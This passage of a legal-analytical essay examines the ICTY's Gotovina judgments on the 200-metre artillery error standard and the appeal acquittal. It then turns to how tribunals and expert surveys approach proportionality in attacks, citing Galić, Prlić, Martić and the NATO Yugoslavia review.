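- **Clustered impacts.** Shells from one salvo can share an error. If the 900 shells came in batches of 40, each with a single common error, then a median miss of 100 metres would still give 56 strays on average. But there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of no strays at all, and a single bad batch would supply 40 of them, about as many as fell near the monitors' building.
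- **Longer errors in range than in deflection.** Shells tend to miss long or short by more than they miss to the side. Suppose that Rajčić's figures, 75 metres in distance and 15 along the axis, meant that half of all shells fall within those limits in each direction. The median miss would still be close to 75 metres, but about 65 of 900 shells would land beyond 200 metres, where the circular model predicts six or seven.

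The last of these shows why the court needed an artillery expert to explain what an "error" of 75 metres meant. If Rajčić meant the largest error he would expect, there should have been almost no strays. If he meant the median error, a few dozen shells would normally land beyond 200 metres, but only about six beyond 300.

A cut-off also wastes much of the information in the craters. It separates a shell at 190 metres from one at 210, though the two are nearly the same as evidence, and it groups the shell at 210 with one at 700. A court could instead ask how much more probable each impact is on one explanation than on the other. Suppose again that the median miss is 100 metres, and that the alternative to aimed fire is random fire over a town of four square kilometres. A shell 190 metres from a target is then about seven times as probable if the gunners aimed at the target as if they fired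 at random, and a shell at 210 metres about four times. Both are evidence of lawful aim, though the second is beyond the cut-off. At 300 metres, the impact is about six times as probable under random fire as under aimed fire, and at 450 metres about 14,000 times.

This graded method still needs a figure for the range of error. If the median miss is 150 metres, the shell at 300 metres again becomes evidence of proper aim, by a factor of about 2.5, and the one at 450 metres favours random fire by only 13 to one. A court could not simply multiply these factors together for all 40 shells, because the shells might share one cause. But it would see which conclusions depend on the missing evidence. It would still have to decide whether any reasonable doubt remained, but it could decide that once, considering the order and the firing reports, without first sorting each crater into one of two categories.

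### Would the judgment have punished careful commanders?

The brief addressed future wars as well as this case. It warned that a 200-metre standard would be "impossible to satisfy and operationally untenable" (quoted in Vukic 2012). Wilson Schoffner, a retired US lieutenant general whose report was attached to the brief, thought the 200-metre test would condemn commanders who had followed accepted technical and tactical standards. International Law Observer's *IHL Experts Analyze the Legal Issues and Implications of the Gotovina Trial* reports that the Emory experts considered Operation Storm a more typical war than one fought with guided bombs. On that view, a strict accuracy test would fall hardest on armies that cannot afford precision weapons.

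Blank's summary calls the result "what amounts to a strict liability standard", meaning guilt without regard to fault. That overstates what the judges did. They considered innocent error and good faith before they found fault, and they never told commanders that every shell must land within 200 metres. But a court that underestimated how widely a commander's guns scatter would still mistake his ordinary misses for crimes.

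The judges readily applied the figure from Knin to three other towns, which supports the worry that its use would spread. A later court or a military lawyer looking for a safe rule might have done the same.

A test that compares craters with declared targets can also reward the wrong behaviour. The defence pointed out to the appeal judges that if the army had fired at the monastery near the UN compound, shells landing in about half of the field there would have passed as near misses. In Benkovac, the lack of detailed records helped the army to get the benefit of the doubt over the firemen's hall. An army might therefore benefit from keeping fewer records and claiming more targets. An army that wanted to terrorise a town could list a plausible target every few hundred metres and shell nearly all of the town while staying within the cut-off. This last danger threatens civilians more than commanders,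 and the critics did not press it.

Two of their objections had little to do with the 200 metres. The Emory experts faulted the judges for ignoring Article 58(b) of the first Additional Protocol, which tells defenders to avoid placing military objectives in or near densely populated areas. Defenders do have that duty, but under Article 51(8) their breach of it does not release the attacker from its own obligations to civilians.

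The critics also attacked the finding that the shelling of Martić's apartment was disproportionate. Corn complained that the judges had never analysed the value of disrupting an enemy leader's command at the decisive moment of an offensive. This criticism is fair, because a court cannot call harm excessive without some idea of the military advantage. His other complaint, that there was no evidence of civilian casualties, misses the point because the rule concerns expected harm. The brief's argument that Gotovina could reasonably have believed most civilians had already left the area is more relevant.

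### The brief's rejection

The prosecution asked the Appeals Chamber to refuse the brief, arguing that the experts repeated trial evidence, recited undisputed legal principles and misunderstood the judgment, as SENSE's *Prosecution Urges Judges to Reject American Experts' Brief* reports. It also said they were not impartial. Corn had testified for Gotovina and confirmed, in the ICTY trial transcript, that his opinion rested on facts and assumptions defence counsel had given him. Another signatory, Eric Talbot Jensen, appeared to describe himself as a consultant to the defence. Gotovina's lawyers replied that Jensen had never advised them and that his CV referred only to work on the brief.

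Corn had asked himself whether he was too biased to judge, so he sent the artillery part of the judgment to former colleagues in the US military's legal service. All of them were as perplexed as he was, but the test was weak because he chose the readers and they shared his background. He was open about his role when he wrote about the brief in public, but the application to the court did not mention his testimony. The defence teams were pleased with Huffman's article. They said it matched what they had argued at trial, according to tportal's *ICTY* (2012).

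On 14 February 2012 the appeal judges rejected the brief. In the ICTY's *Decision on Application and Proposed Amicus Curiae Brief* (2012), they explained that such briefs should generally be limited to questions of law, while this one reinterpreted the evidence, which was the parties' job. They added that the failure to mention Corn's testimony and Jensen's apparent role raised concerns about the brief's objectivity.

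Stephanie Carvin, a scholar of international relations, found this "wanting" in Duck of Minerva's *More on Gotovina* (2012). She thought the judges had used technicalities, including the brief's excessive length, to avoid a serious question. But they had waived the length limit and considered the whole document. She was right that they had not answered its criticisms, so the refusal is not evidence for or against the 200-metre figure. Some of the experts' material still came before the judges. Gotovina had already attached the same three expert reports to his own request to admit new evidence, and in May his lawyers presented the main objections.

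## Why did the Appeals Chamber reject the number, and what did it leave open?

Before the May 2012 hearing, the appeal judges sent both sides four questions. One was whether the trial judges had erred in applying a 200-metre range of error, according to a commentary that Vukic reposted in *The Appeal hearing is on now*. On 16 November 2012, all five appeal judges held that the trial judges had gone wrong in deriving the figure, as the ICTY transcript of that day's hearing records.

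The judges disagreed about what followed from this. Theodor Meron, Patrick Robinson and Mehmet Güney held that without the 200-metre standard nobody could find the shelling unlawful, and they acquitted both generals. Carmel Agius would have upheld the finding of unlawful shelling. Fausto Pocar thought the majority had given no proper reason for reversing it, and wrote that their judgment "contradicts any sense of justice".

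### A distance with no source

The Appeals Chamber found that the trial judges' paragraph on accuracy adopted a margin of error without linking it to any evidence or explaining how they arrived at it. These are separate faults, since a court could have good evidence for a figure but forget to set it out.

On appeal, the prosecution defended the 200-metre figure as a generous upper limit. The appeal judges replied that the trial judges had not defended it that way, and then showed that nobody could derive it from the testimony. Konings had assumed a distance of 14.5 kilometres, but the Croatian weapons were 18 to 27 kilometres from their targets. Rajčić's figures for the 130-millimetre gun were far below 200 metres, and he did not appear to have considered wind, temperature and the other factors that Konings listed. Only Leslie had given a figure for the rocket launchers, and the trial judges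 had declined to rely on it, partly because he had not said which sources of error he was counting. The trial judges had not said which sources they were counting in their own figure either, and this is probably the most damaging point in the appeal judgment.

The trial judges had also used 200 metres for all four towns, although firing distances differed by up to eight kilometres and the judges seemed to accept that errors grow with distance. They made no findings about wind or air temperature at any of the towns.

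The appeal judges accepted that the prosecution was partly to blame, because it had not offered detailed evidence on these factors. But that did not entitle the trial judges to fill the gap themselves. The appeal judges wrote that the accuracy of artillery in particular conditions is "a highly technical subject", and that conclusions about it need evidence. The trial judges had no adequate estimate of how widely the guns' fire scattered, which an evidential cut-off of this kind depends on.

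### From a bad number to an acquittal

Rejecting the figure did not settle whether the shelling was lawful, so the majority also had to decide how much of the trial judgment depended on it. They called the distance between crater and target "the cornerstone and the organising principle" of the trial judges' analysis, because the trial judges had counted every crater within 200 metres of a legitimate target as lawful and every crater beyond it as evidence of an indiscriminate attack. That is a fair description of the results, but it gives little weight to an intermediate step, in which the trial judges asked whether error could explain the distant shells in Knin and decided that it could not.

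The majority then considered innocent explanations for where the shells fell, since the prosecution had to rule these out. Without an established range of error, the majority wrote, they could not rule out that every crater in the trial judgment came from a shell aimed at a lawful target. Many shells landing more than 200 metres from identified targets might only mean that the guns were less accurate than the trial judges had assumed, and the spread of craters across Knin might reflect the spread of targets there.

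The Appeals Chamber also raised the possibility that the gunners shelling Knin had fired at targets of opportunity, which are targets an army has not planned for but notices during the fighting, such as a moving tank or truck. This mattered because the trial judges had measured each crater's distance from fixed targets. A shell that landed 450 metres from the nearest barracks could have narrowly missed a passing truck.

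The trial judges had dismissed this explanation because they found no proof that Croatian observers could see into the town. The majority thought this wrongly put the burden of proof on the defence. According to testimony, Croatian soldiers had watched Knin through binoculars in the days before the attack. The army also had 22 artillery observation points in the surrounding mountains. One shell had hit a police car, and Serb tanks and trucks had driven past the UN compound on the second day. Given this evidence, the majority held that it was unreasonable to conclude that none of the shelling of Knin was aimed at moving targets.

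Together, the two possibilities gave the judges a reasonable doubt about even the most distant craters in Knin. In a footnote, they mentioned Gotovina's claim that only 13 impacts would fall outside the range of error if it were widened to Leslie's 400 metres. They did not check this count and noted only that the prosecution had not rebutted it. The count does show how much depended on the cut-off, since 200 metres had left at least 50 stray shells in Knin alone. But 13 impacts would still fall outside the wider range, and Leslie's figure was only for a first shot.

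The majority gave less reasoning for the other three towns, Benkovac, Gračac and Obrovac. They agreed with the trial judges that there was no sign of moving targets there. That left inaccuracy as their only innocent explanation for shells that landed about 700 metres from the nearest target in Benkovac and about 800 metres from the nearest one in Gračac. They did not discuss those craters separately, which seems to be the weakest part of the ruling.

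The trial judges had also relied on evidence other than craters. The appeals majority found each piece too weak to support the finding, and the dissenters disagreed.

| Evidence | Majority's reason for discounting it | Reply in dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Gotovina's order to put the towns "under artillery fire" | The passage was short and did not explicitly call for unlawful attacks | Agius: the judges should ask what the order adds to the other evidence, not whether it is enough alone |
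| Firing reports that gave no specific target | Some were incomplete or in code, and the trial judges had found them inconclusive | Agius: the trial judges read them alongside witness testimony as well as craters |
| Seven witnesses in Knin who described indiscriminate shelling | Many witnesses had little artillery training and could have mistaken where shells fell | Agius: that warning covered all the witnesses from Knin, and the trial judges still chose to rely on these seven |
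| Gotovina's remark at Brioni that his forces could destroy Knin "in a few hours" | He may have been describing what his army could do, not what it meant to do | Pocar: the trial judges had considered innocent readings of the meeting and rejected them |

The majority concluded that no reasonable court could find beyond reasonable doubt that the army had attacked the towns unlawfully. It then reversed the finding of a joint criminal enterprise, because the trial judges had interpreted the Brioni meeting in light of the shelling. All the convictions depended on that enterprise, so the majority reversed them too. It declined to convict the generals on other grounds, such as failing to punish their soldiers' crimes, and ordered their immediate release. Robinson explained that he would not order a retrial, partly because the events dated from 1995 and Gotovina had already served about seven years.

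### Did the distant craters need a cut-off?

Agius's best argument was that the evidence about accuracy still stood after the Appeals Chamber rejected the 200-metre standard. The testimony of Konings, Rajčić and Leslie implied that the further a shell landed from a target, the less likely it was that anyone had aimed it at that target. He thought it also implied that a miss of more than 400 metres was very unlikely. A reasonable court could therefore treat a crater 700 or 800 metres from any target as suspicious without deciding the exact limit of ordinary error.

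He added that the majority had named no range of error, so they could increase it "ad infinitum" to cover any crater. That, he argued, would make it practically impossible to prove an indiscriminate attack from craters alone.

The simple model of misses in the previous section gives a rough test of his argument. At least five shells in Knin fell about 450 metres or more from the nearest identified target. For 900 properly aimed shells to produce five such misses, the median miss would have to be about 165 metres. That is more than twice Rajčić's figure of 75 metres, and it would put about a third of all the shells more than 200 metres from their targets. The prosecution therefore needed to show that the Croatian guns and rockets were more accurate than a 165-metre median miss implies, which it could do without a cut-off.

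It is not clear from the trial record that it had done so. Nobody had said how much less accurate the rockets were than the guns. A wrong coordinate or faulty ammunition can also make a few shells land far from the target while the rest land close to it, and Gotovina had raised both negligence and malfunction on appeal. The distant craters look suspicious, but whether they prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt is a closer question than either the majority or Agius acknowledged.

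Some of Agius's other arguments are less convincing. He pointed out that the army used ten-digit coordinates, which let it plot a target to within a metre. But plotting a target precisely doesn't mean that shells will land close to it. He also asked how an army accurate enough to hit a moving police car could miss fixed targets by hundreds of metres. But one hit among 900 shells may have been luck, and that objection would apply equally if the majority wanted to treat the hit as evidence of aimed fire.

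His argument about where the vehicles had been was stronger. The trial judges had found that the limited evidence of Serb movements, apart from the police car, did not relate to the monitors' building, the hospital, the eastern outskirts or the field by the UN compound, where the stray shells fell. A truck in another part of town would not explain the four shells that fell beside the hospital. The majority could reply that the prosecution had to prove there was no truck near the hospital, but they did not address the point directly.

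Pocar, by contrast, objected that the majority had rejected the 200-metre standard without saying whether the correct one was 400 metres, 100 or 0. He regarded the standard as a legal tool, a "presumption of legality" that favoured the defence. He argued that appeal judges who reject a legal standard must either state the correct one and apply it or send the case back to the trial judges.

This is only half persuasive. How widely a gun's shells scatter is a factual question. Judges who had just found the evidence on it inadequate could not answer it themselves, and replacing the figure with their own would have repeated the original mistake. But Pocar also raised a legal question, which the majority could have answered. He asked whether a court may presume at all that shells landing within a set distance of a target are lawful, or must apply the ordinary rules on military objectives, proportionality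 and precautions to the evidence.

### The shelling of Martić's apartment

In the case's one proportionality finding, the trial judges held that the risk to civilians around Milan Martić's apartment was excessive, without putting a figure on either that risk or the military advantage. The finding did not depend on the 200-metre cut-off, and Pocar thought it should have survived when the Appeals Chamber rejected the cut-off.

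In paragraph 82, the majority considered the trial judges' analysis "of limited value" as evidence of a wider indiscriminate attack on Knin. The majority noted that Martić was a lawful target, that the analysis was "not based on a concrete assessment of comparative military advantage", and that it included no findings on the resulting damage or casualties.

The first two criticisms are fair. An attack can do excessive harm and still have a military target, so excessive fire at Martić's home does not show that the army was aiming at the whole town. The trial judges also described the danger to residents in some detail but said much less about what the army stood to gain.

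The majority's criticism about casualties is odd, because the proportionality rule concerns expected harm. Agius argued this, saying that the number and type of shells, the firing distance, the residential surroundings and the time of day were enough. He was right about casualties, but those facts do not measure the military advantage, so they do not address the majority's other criticism.

The majority left open whether the attack on Martić had been proportionate, saying in footnote 252 that they need not consider Gotovina's argument that the trial judges had got this wrong. The trial judges' finding is therefore poor authority for either side in a later case. The appeal judges wanted to see how the trial judges had assessed the value of disrupting Martić's command, as well as how they had reached 200 metres. This suggests that leaving out numbers would not have protected the trial judges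 from criticism.

### The dispute over the standard of review

Much of the academic criticism is about whether the majority were entitled to reassess the evidence at all. When the alleged mistake is one of fact, the tribunal's appeal judges are supposed to defer to the trial judges, who heard the witnesses, and may replace a finding only if no reasonable court could have reached it. If the trial judges applied the wrong legal test, however, the appeal judges state the right one and may then decide for themselves whether the evidence proves the disputed fact.

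The majority treated the trial judges' failure to explain the 200 metres as an error of law, so they said they would consider the remaining evidence "de novo", meaning afresh, to see whether the conclusions about the craters still stood. They did this in three paragraphs, which Agius found "quite staggering" for a trial judgment of more than 1,300 pages, about 200 of them on the shelling.

Summers (2015) argues in *The Surprising Acquittals in the Gotovina and Perišić Cases* that the majority had no authority for this step. He found no earlier case in which the tribunal's appeal judges had reviewed evidence afresh because of a missing explanation. The majority cited *Kalimanzira*, an appeal from the Rwanda tribunal, but Summers thinks it gives ambiguous support at best. The judges there were examining two uncorroborated identifications, for which courts already demand fuller reasons than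 usual, and they applied a different test to each witness.

In his view, the majority could either treat the 200 metres as a factual mistake and defer to any reasonable finding, or identify a wrong legal test and replace it with the right one. Instead, he says, they found a factual mistake, called it a legal one and substituted their own view of the evidence. CILJ's *The ICTY Appeals Judgement in Prosecutor v Gotovina and Markač* also suggests the majority may have confused the two kinds of error.

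The choice of test could have changed the outcome. A judge who defers to the trial court asks whether any reasonable court could have convicted on the remaining evidence, and Agius was sure that one could. Under the other test, the judge considers the evidence afresh and decides whether she herself has a reasonable doubt. The majority said they would consider the evidence afresh, but they concluded that "no reasonable trier of fact" could find the attacks unlawful, which is the language of the deferential test. It is therefore hard to tell which test decided the case.

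The majority's position has some merit. Deference makes sense when trial judges have explained their reasoning, and here they gave none for the 200 metres. But that is at least as good a reason to send the case back for a proper explanation as it is to acquit.

Opinion on the acquittal was sharply divided. Summers lists Gary Solis among its supporters and Marko Milanovic among its critics. Solis called it "a sound appellate course correction", while Milanovic called the affair an "omnishambles". Croatians celebrated and Serbians were outraged, according to Jens Ohlin, whom Summers cites. *Acquittal of Gotovina and Markač* (Nakarada, 2013) called the ruling a blow to reconciliation between the two countries. Misetic, one of Gotovina's lawyers, wrote on his blog in reply to the dissents that a fair assessment of the "totality of the evidence" showed both men to be innocent.

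Critics can also point out that all three trial judges had convicted, so with Agius and Pocar, five of the eight judges who ruled on the generals were against acquittal. Summers recalls an earlier warning that the tribunal's structure allowed three appeal judges to overrule five colleagues, including everyone who had heard the witnesses. That is a reasonable worry about how the tribunal worked, but it doesn't support the 200-metre standard, which none of the five appeal judges defended.

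### What the judges did not decide

In footnote 192, the appeal judges wrote that in discussing accuracy they were analysing the trial judges' reasoning "rather than taking a position" on whether it would be lawful to use weapons with particular ranges of error in particular contexts.

This left a large gap, because the acquittal depended on the possibility that the Croatian weapons were very inaccurate. If a gun may well miss by 700 metres, a court cannot be sure that a crater far from any military target shows unlawful intent. But an army that fires such a gun into a town may be making an indiscriminate attack, because it cannot direct the shells at a specific target. It must also expect some shells to land among civilians, which affects whether the expected harm is excessive.

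The prosecution tried to argue at the appeal hearing that some of these weapons were "inherently indiscriminate" in a town and that the shelling as a whole was disproportionate. The judges refused to consider either argument because the prosecution had not properly developed them in its written briefs. This was fair to the defendants, who should not have to answer a new case at the last hearing. But the *Gotovina* appeal therefore did not settle whether the Croatian army's guns and rockets were accurate enough to be fired lawfully into inhabited towns from such distances.

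Pocar complained that the majority had found errors "without providing the necessary guidance to other trial chambers". Ariav's title, *Hardly the Tadić of Targeting*, expresses a similar disappointment. *Tadić* was the tribunal's first case, and its appeal judges did a great deal to define the law of civil wars. A commander who studied the *Gotovina* appeal would not learn how accurate his guns must be before he may use them in a town, or how to compare the likely harm to civilians with the military gain.

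But the appeal judges did not object to using a number. Gotovina had complained that the trial judges used their crater-by-crater method without warning him or putting it to the expert witnesses. The appeal judges rejected this complaint and repeated that trial judges may choose how to assess evidence unless their approach leads to an unreasonable result. They criticised the lack of evidence for this figure, the lack of an explanation, and the use of one distance for different guns at different ranges. A court could meet all of these objections by hearing expert evidence on each weapon and setting a separate margin for each town.

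The majority gave the lack of "any dependable range of error estimation" as a reason for their doubt, so a better number would have been useful to them. But that number would still have measured how far shells stray from their targets. The appeals judges took no position on a figure for how many civilian lives a military advantage is worth, because neither the trial judges nor the parties had proposed one.

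## How do courts judge proportionality without a number, and do experts agree?

International judges decide whether civilian harm was excessive by asking what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. They have no fixed ratio for weighing that harm against military advantage. The reasonable-commander test protects commanders from being judged in hindsight and stops them from relying on values that only they hold. But courts can reach consistent answers with it only if real commanders and lawyers would mostly agree, and experiments suggest that they do not.

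### An imagined commander

The Yugoslavia tribunal (ICTY) set out the test in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), the trial of the general who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo from September 1992 to August 1994. The judges imagined "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position who made reasonable use of what he could find out, and asked whether that person could have expected the attack to cause excessive civilian casualties.

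A commander who leaves a surveillance report unread has not made reasonable use of his information, so he cannot rely on his ignorance of its contents. But a court may not fault him for not knowing a fact he had no way of learning. The judges cited a 1992 Canadian military manual that refers to "what a reasonable person would do" and also calls for considering commanders' honest judgement and the urgent conditions in which they work. Australian and New Zealand manuals had similar passages, so the judges were partly holding Galić to instructions that armies had written for themselves.

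To convict someone of a disproportionate attack, the prosecution must also prove that he launched it wilfully, knowing of the circumstances that made excessive casualties likely. On this wording, it does not have to prove that he thought the casualties excessive. An officer who knew that a hundred people were in the square could be convicted even if he thought a hundred was not many.

The phrase "reasonable military commander" is better known from a report on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999. According to ICTY, the tribunal's prosecutor, Louise Arbour, set up a group of lawyers, military analysts and other experts that May to examine complaints about the campaign. In its report, which ICTY published in 2000, the group thought it unlikely that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would give the same relative values to military advantage and civilian injury. It also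 expected commanders from different military traditions to disagree in close cases. The group suggested using the values of the reasonable military commander, and thought that such commanders would often agree that an attack was clearly disproportionate. An easy case, in its view, would be bombing a refugee camp whose only military significance was that people there were knitting socks for soldiers.

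The standard appeared in the Canadian manual eight years before this report, which commentators sometimes credit with inventing it. The report added a choice about whose values count. It predicted that the lawyer and the commander would disagree, and it favored the commander without saying why. Commanders know more about what a bridge or a gun battery is worth in a battle, but knowing the military advantage does not make them better judges of how much a civilian's life should count against it.

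Henderson and Reece, in *Proportionality under International Humanitarian Law*, read the standard as objective but qualified. A court asks what a reasonable person would have concluded, so a commander's sincerity is not enough. But the court must imagine that person with a commander's training and experience, in the position of the accused, with the same reports and the same shortage of time. Henderson and Reece also note that judges have done little to explain the treaties' key terms.

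The authors of the NATO report listed four questions that remain after everyone accepts the proportionality rule:

- What relative values should an attacker give to military advantage and civilian harm?
- What should the attacker include in each total?
- Over what period and area should the attacker measure them?
- How much danger must a commander accept for his own troops in order to spare civilians?

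They left the relative values to the reasonable commander. In the notation used earlier, where an attack is excessive if H > r × A, this standard gives a court a good deal of guidance on estimating the harm H and the advantage A. But the court must take r from an imaginary person, and nobody has established what r he would use.

### A football match, a bridge and a train

The *Galić* judges applied the test to the shelling of a football match. On 1 June 1993 residents of Dobrinja, a suburb of Sarajevo, held a tournament in a car park hidden from the Serb lines by blocks of flats. About 200 people were watching when two mortar shells landed within seconds of each other, killing more than ten people and injuring about a hundred.

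The majority first considered whether the gunners were aiming at a military target. Two witnesses said that soldiers used a nuclear shelter about 100 metres away. The majority ruled out the shelter as the target because mortar shells could do little damage to it, and because the second shell landed almost where the first had, no closer to the shelter. The judges did not need a fixed distance to infer this. Under the cut-off that other judges used in *Gotovina*, both shells would have counted as fired at the shelter, if it was a lawful target.

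There were also soldiers in the crowd, off duty and unarmed. The witnesses in the ICTY judgment disagreed about how many:

| Evidence | Soldiers' share |
|---|---|
| The referee | Nobody in uniform, though some may have been off-duty soldiers |
| A spectator aged 12 | 20 to 30% of the crowd |
| A spectator aged 15 | A third to a half of the crowd |
| The local brigade commander | About half of the casualties |
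| His brigade's report that day | 61 of 98 casualties, or 62% |

If 20% of the 200 people were soldiers, there were four civilians for every soldier. If the brigade's casualty figures were typical of the whole crowd, there were about 0.6 civilians for every soldier. The majority did not choose between these estimates. It found no evidence that the Serb forces knew about the match. It added that the attack would have been unlawful even if they had known and had meant to hit the soldiers, because an attack on such a crowd, which included numerous children, would "clearly be expected" to cause excessive harm.

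That conclusion seems right if soldiers were a small minority, but "clearly" is a strong word if the brigade's figures are correct, because the shells put 61 off-duty soldiers out of action, and off-duty soldiers are lawful targets. The judges called the number of soldiers significant but didn't say what killing or wounding them would have been worth to the attackers. They didn't need to, because they classed the shelling as indiscriminate, so their remark about proportionality did not decide the case. One of the three judges, Rafael Nieto-Navia, dissented on this incident.

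The Old Bridge at Mostar raised a different difficulty, because the harm was not mainly death or injury. Bosnian Croat forces destroyed the sixteenth-century bridge with tank fire in November 1993. In the *Prlić* case, the trial judges accepted in 2013 that it was a military target, since the Bosnian army was using it to move fighters and supplies. But a majority held that destroying it was disproportionate, because this left Muslim residents on one bank of the river almost cut off and had a very serious psychological effect on the town's Muslim population. The judges did not try to express these harms as a number of casualties, which would have been impossible.

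In 2017 a majority of the appeal judges reversed this finding. The crime was wanton destruction not justified by military necessity, and the majority reasoned that destroying a military target could not be wanton if it offered a definite military advantage. Judge Pocar dissented. The majority may be right about that crime, but finding some military advantage does not show that the attack was proportionate.

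The NATO report describes a case in which its committee had trouble agreeing, even with a cockpit video to study. On 12 April 1999, a NATO aircraft launched two laser-guided bombs at a railway bridge over the Grdelica gorge in Serbia. A passenger train was crossing, and at least ten people died. General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander in Europe, said that the airman guiding the first bomb had seen the train less than a second before impact. The airman then aimed the second bomb at the other end of the bridge, but the train had slid forward and the bomb hit it too. Ekkehard Wenz, a German who analysed the video, argued that the airman had considerably more time to react than NATO claimed.

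The review committee thought that the train had not been the target. Its members were divided over whether the airman had been reckless in releasing the second bomb, but agreed that the incident did not call for a criminal investigation. Although they disagreed about recklessness rather than excessive harm, their division is a reason not to expect much agreement among commanders who have only minutes to decide.

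The same report also considered the campaign as a whole. NATO had released 23,614 munitions and killed about 500 civilians, or roughly one for every 47 munitions. According to the report, these figures did not suggest a campaign aimed at causing substantial civilian casualties. That inference about aim is reasonable, but an average cannot show that any particular strike was proportionate, because strikes that kill nobody do not make it lawful to carry out one that does excessive harm. Human Rights Watch had found that more than 60% of the deaths occurred in 12 of the 90 incidents it documented.

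### Measuring the rockets that hit Zagreb

A number was much more useful in the trial of Milan Martić, the Krajina Serb president whose apartment the Croatian army shelled in August 1995. On 2 and 3 May that year, rockets fired on Martić's orders killed seven people and injured 214 in Zagreb, Croatia's capital.

According to the ICTY trial judgment of June 2007, the M-87 Orkan was an unguided rocket with a maximum range of 50 kilometres, and the crews fired it from between 47 and 51 kilometres away. Each rocket opened 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground and scattered 288 bomblets over about two hectares. Each bomblet contained 420 pellets that could kill at up to ten metres. At maximum range, the rocket could open about 1,000 metres from the intended point in any direction. Jožef Poje testified that its dispersion at 49 kilometres was an ellipse of 972 by 1,032 metres.

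It is unclear from the judgment whether these two figures are the ellipse's full widths or half-widths. If they are full widths, the ellipse covers about 0.8 square kilometres. If they are half-widths, which would better fit the error of 1,000 metres in any direction, it covers about 3.2. The Krajina Serb army said it had fired at the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. The ministry complex measured 300 by 400 metres, or 15% of the smaller ellipse and 4% of the larger one. Rockets tend to bunch towards the middle, so the chance of hitting the complex would have been higher than those percentages. But the crews probably still had to expect most of their rockets to open over something else. Of the three targets, they hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

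The judges concluded that the Orkan, fired from that distance, was "incapable of hitting specific targets", so it did not matter to them whether Zagreb contained military targets. They found that Martić knew what the rockets would do, especially on the second day, after extensive media coverage of the first day's casualties. They inferred from his knowledge and the nature of the weapon that he had deliberately targeted the civilian population.

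The appeal judges upheld this conviction in the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008). Judges Fausto Pocar, who presided, and Mehmet Güney later heard the *Gotovina* appeal too. The two rulings are compatible. In *Martić*, the judges had a figure for the error of the weapon the crews used, at the range from which they fired it. That error was also so large that a few hundred metres more or less would not have changed the result, whereas in *Gotovina* a few hundred metres decided which shells counted as evidence of a crime.

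The *Martić* judges used the rocket's dispersion as a factual estimate to help decide whether the attack was indiscriminate. They did not have to compare the harm to civilians with any military advantage, so the case does not help with r.

### The same facts, different limits

In 2007, Wright questioned a panel of three experts, who gave very different accounts of what "excessive" means. Three people are too few to show how much experts disagree in general, but researchers have since tested much larger groups.

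Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, in *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, ran an experiment on targeted killings with 331 lawyers and legal academics. Participants' judgments of proportionality responded to the facts that ought to matter, but they were also strongly correlated with ideological preferences. The correlation does not prove that ideology caused the judgments, but it is what one would expect if participants had their own views of how much civilian harm a given military advantage justifies.

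*Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) studied the proportionality rule in war directly. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, where co-author Sulitzeanu-Kenan is a researcher, the participants included 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 military officers from the United States and Israel, and a comparison group of laypeople. They judged how many civilian deaths would be acceptable as a side effect of attacks on lawful military targets.

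The researchers checked whether people in the same group gave similar answers (convergence), whether the answers changed when a relevant fact changed (sensitivity), and whether the answers were unaffected by factors that should make no difference (robustness). The experts and officers did well on sensitivity, unlike the laypeople. But the experts did not reach a reasonable level of convergence.

People can adjust their judgments to the facts and still disagree widely. Suppose three officers each state the most civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a nearly useless mortar, and then to destroy a headquarters with five times the military value.

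| Officer | Mortar | Headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 100 |

All three would score perfectly on sensitivity to the target's value, because each accepts five times as many deaths for the headquarters as for the other target. But C accepts 20 times as many deaths as A for either target. In the garage strike described earlier, where twelve deaths were expected, A and B would refuse and C would go ahead.

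This is a serious problem for a criminal court. If all three officers count as reasonable, the judges cannot convict a commander who stays within C's limit, because a reasonable commander might have done the same. The most permissive officer the court still considers reasonable then sets the legal limit. The court could call C unreasonable because twenty deaths are too many for one mortar, but then it would be using its own view of what is excessive to decide who is reasonable.

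The standard also doesn't specify which army the reasonable commander belongs to. According to The Jerusalem Post's *IDI study reveals*, the Israeli officers in the study were less tolerant of high civilian casualties than the Americans. *IHL's Reasonable Military Commander Standard and Culture* argues that lawyers should discuss such cultural influences openly, but warns that this could lead to relativism. If courts judged each commander by the customs of his own army, the same family would have less legal protection from one air force than from another, even though the proportionality rule binds both.

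However, the experiments may exaggerate how much people disagree about the exchange rate r. A short description of a target leaves out much of what a commander would want to know, and people fill the gaps differently. If one officer imagines that destroying a headquarters will end a battle and another thinks it will delay the enemy by an hour, they may accept very different numbers of deaths while using the same r. A real commander has a staff, a legal adviser and detailed intelligence, which should reduce such disagreement.

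But experts also disagree about questions that arise in real cases. In *Targeting and Proportionality during the NATO Bombing Campaign against Yugoslavia*, Fenrick (2001) thought that NATO had classified an unusually wide range of objects as military objectives in its 1999 campaign. Henderson and Reece discuss whether an attacker must count harm that is expected only in the long term. People who disagree about such questions would reach different verdicts even if they all used the same r.

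### Would disagreement justify fixing a number?

One response is that wide disagreement is why the law needs a number. At present, whether an army bombs an apartment block may depend on which officer is on duty. With a fixed number, officers would at least apply the same standard to the residents of every block. The law often draws lines like this. The voting age of eighteen is somewhat arbitrary, but it is better than letting each polling clerk decide who is mature enough to vote.

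This is a good argument for having some fixed limit, but an exchange rate is harder to fix than a voting age because military advantage has no common unit like the year. Suppose the law set r at five civilian deaths per unit of advantage and counted the mortar as one unit. Officer C, who would accept 20 deaths, would have to stop at five. But if C could rate the target himself, he could call the mortar four units and still accept 20 deaths. The officers would then disagree about A instead of r. To prevent this, somebody would also have to publish values for targets, but the value of a mortar depends on whether it is about to shell a battalion.

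It is also unclear where the number would come from. The gap between the Israeli and American officers in *Unreliable Protection* does not look like random error around a true value. Averaging the answers of all 523 experts and officers would shrink independent random errors by a factor of about 23, the square root of 523, but a survey with more Americans would still produce a higher limit, and no amount of extra data would show which mix of nationalities was correct. Averaging officers' answers would also leave out the people who live near the targets.

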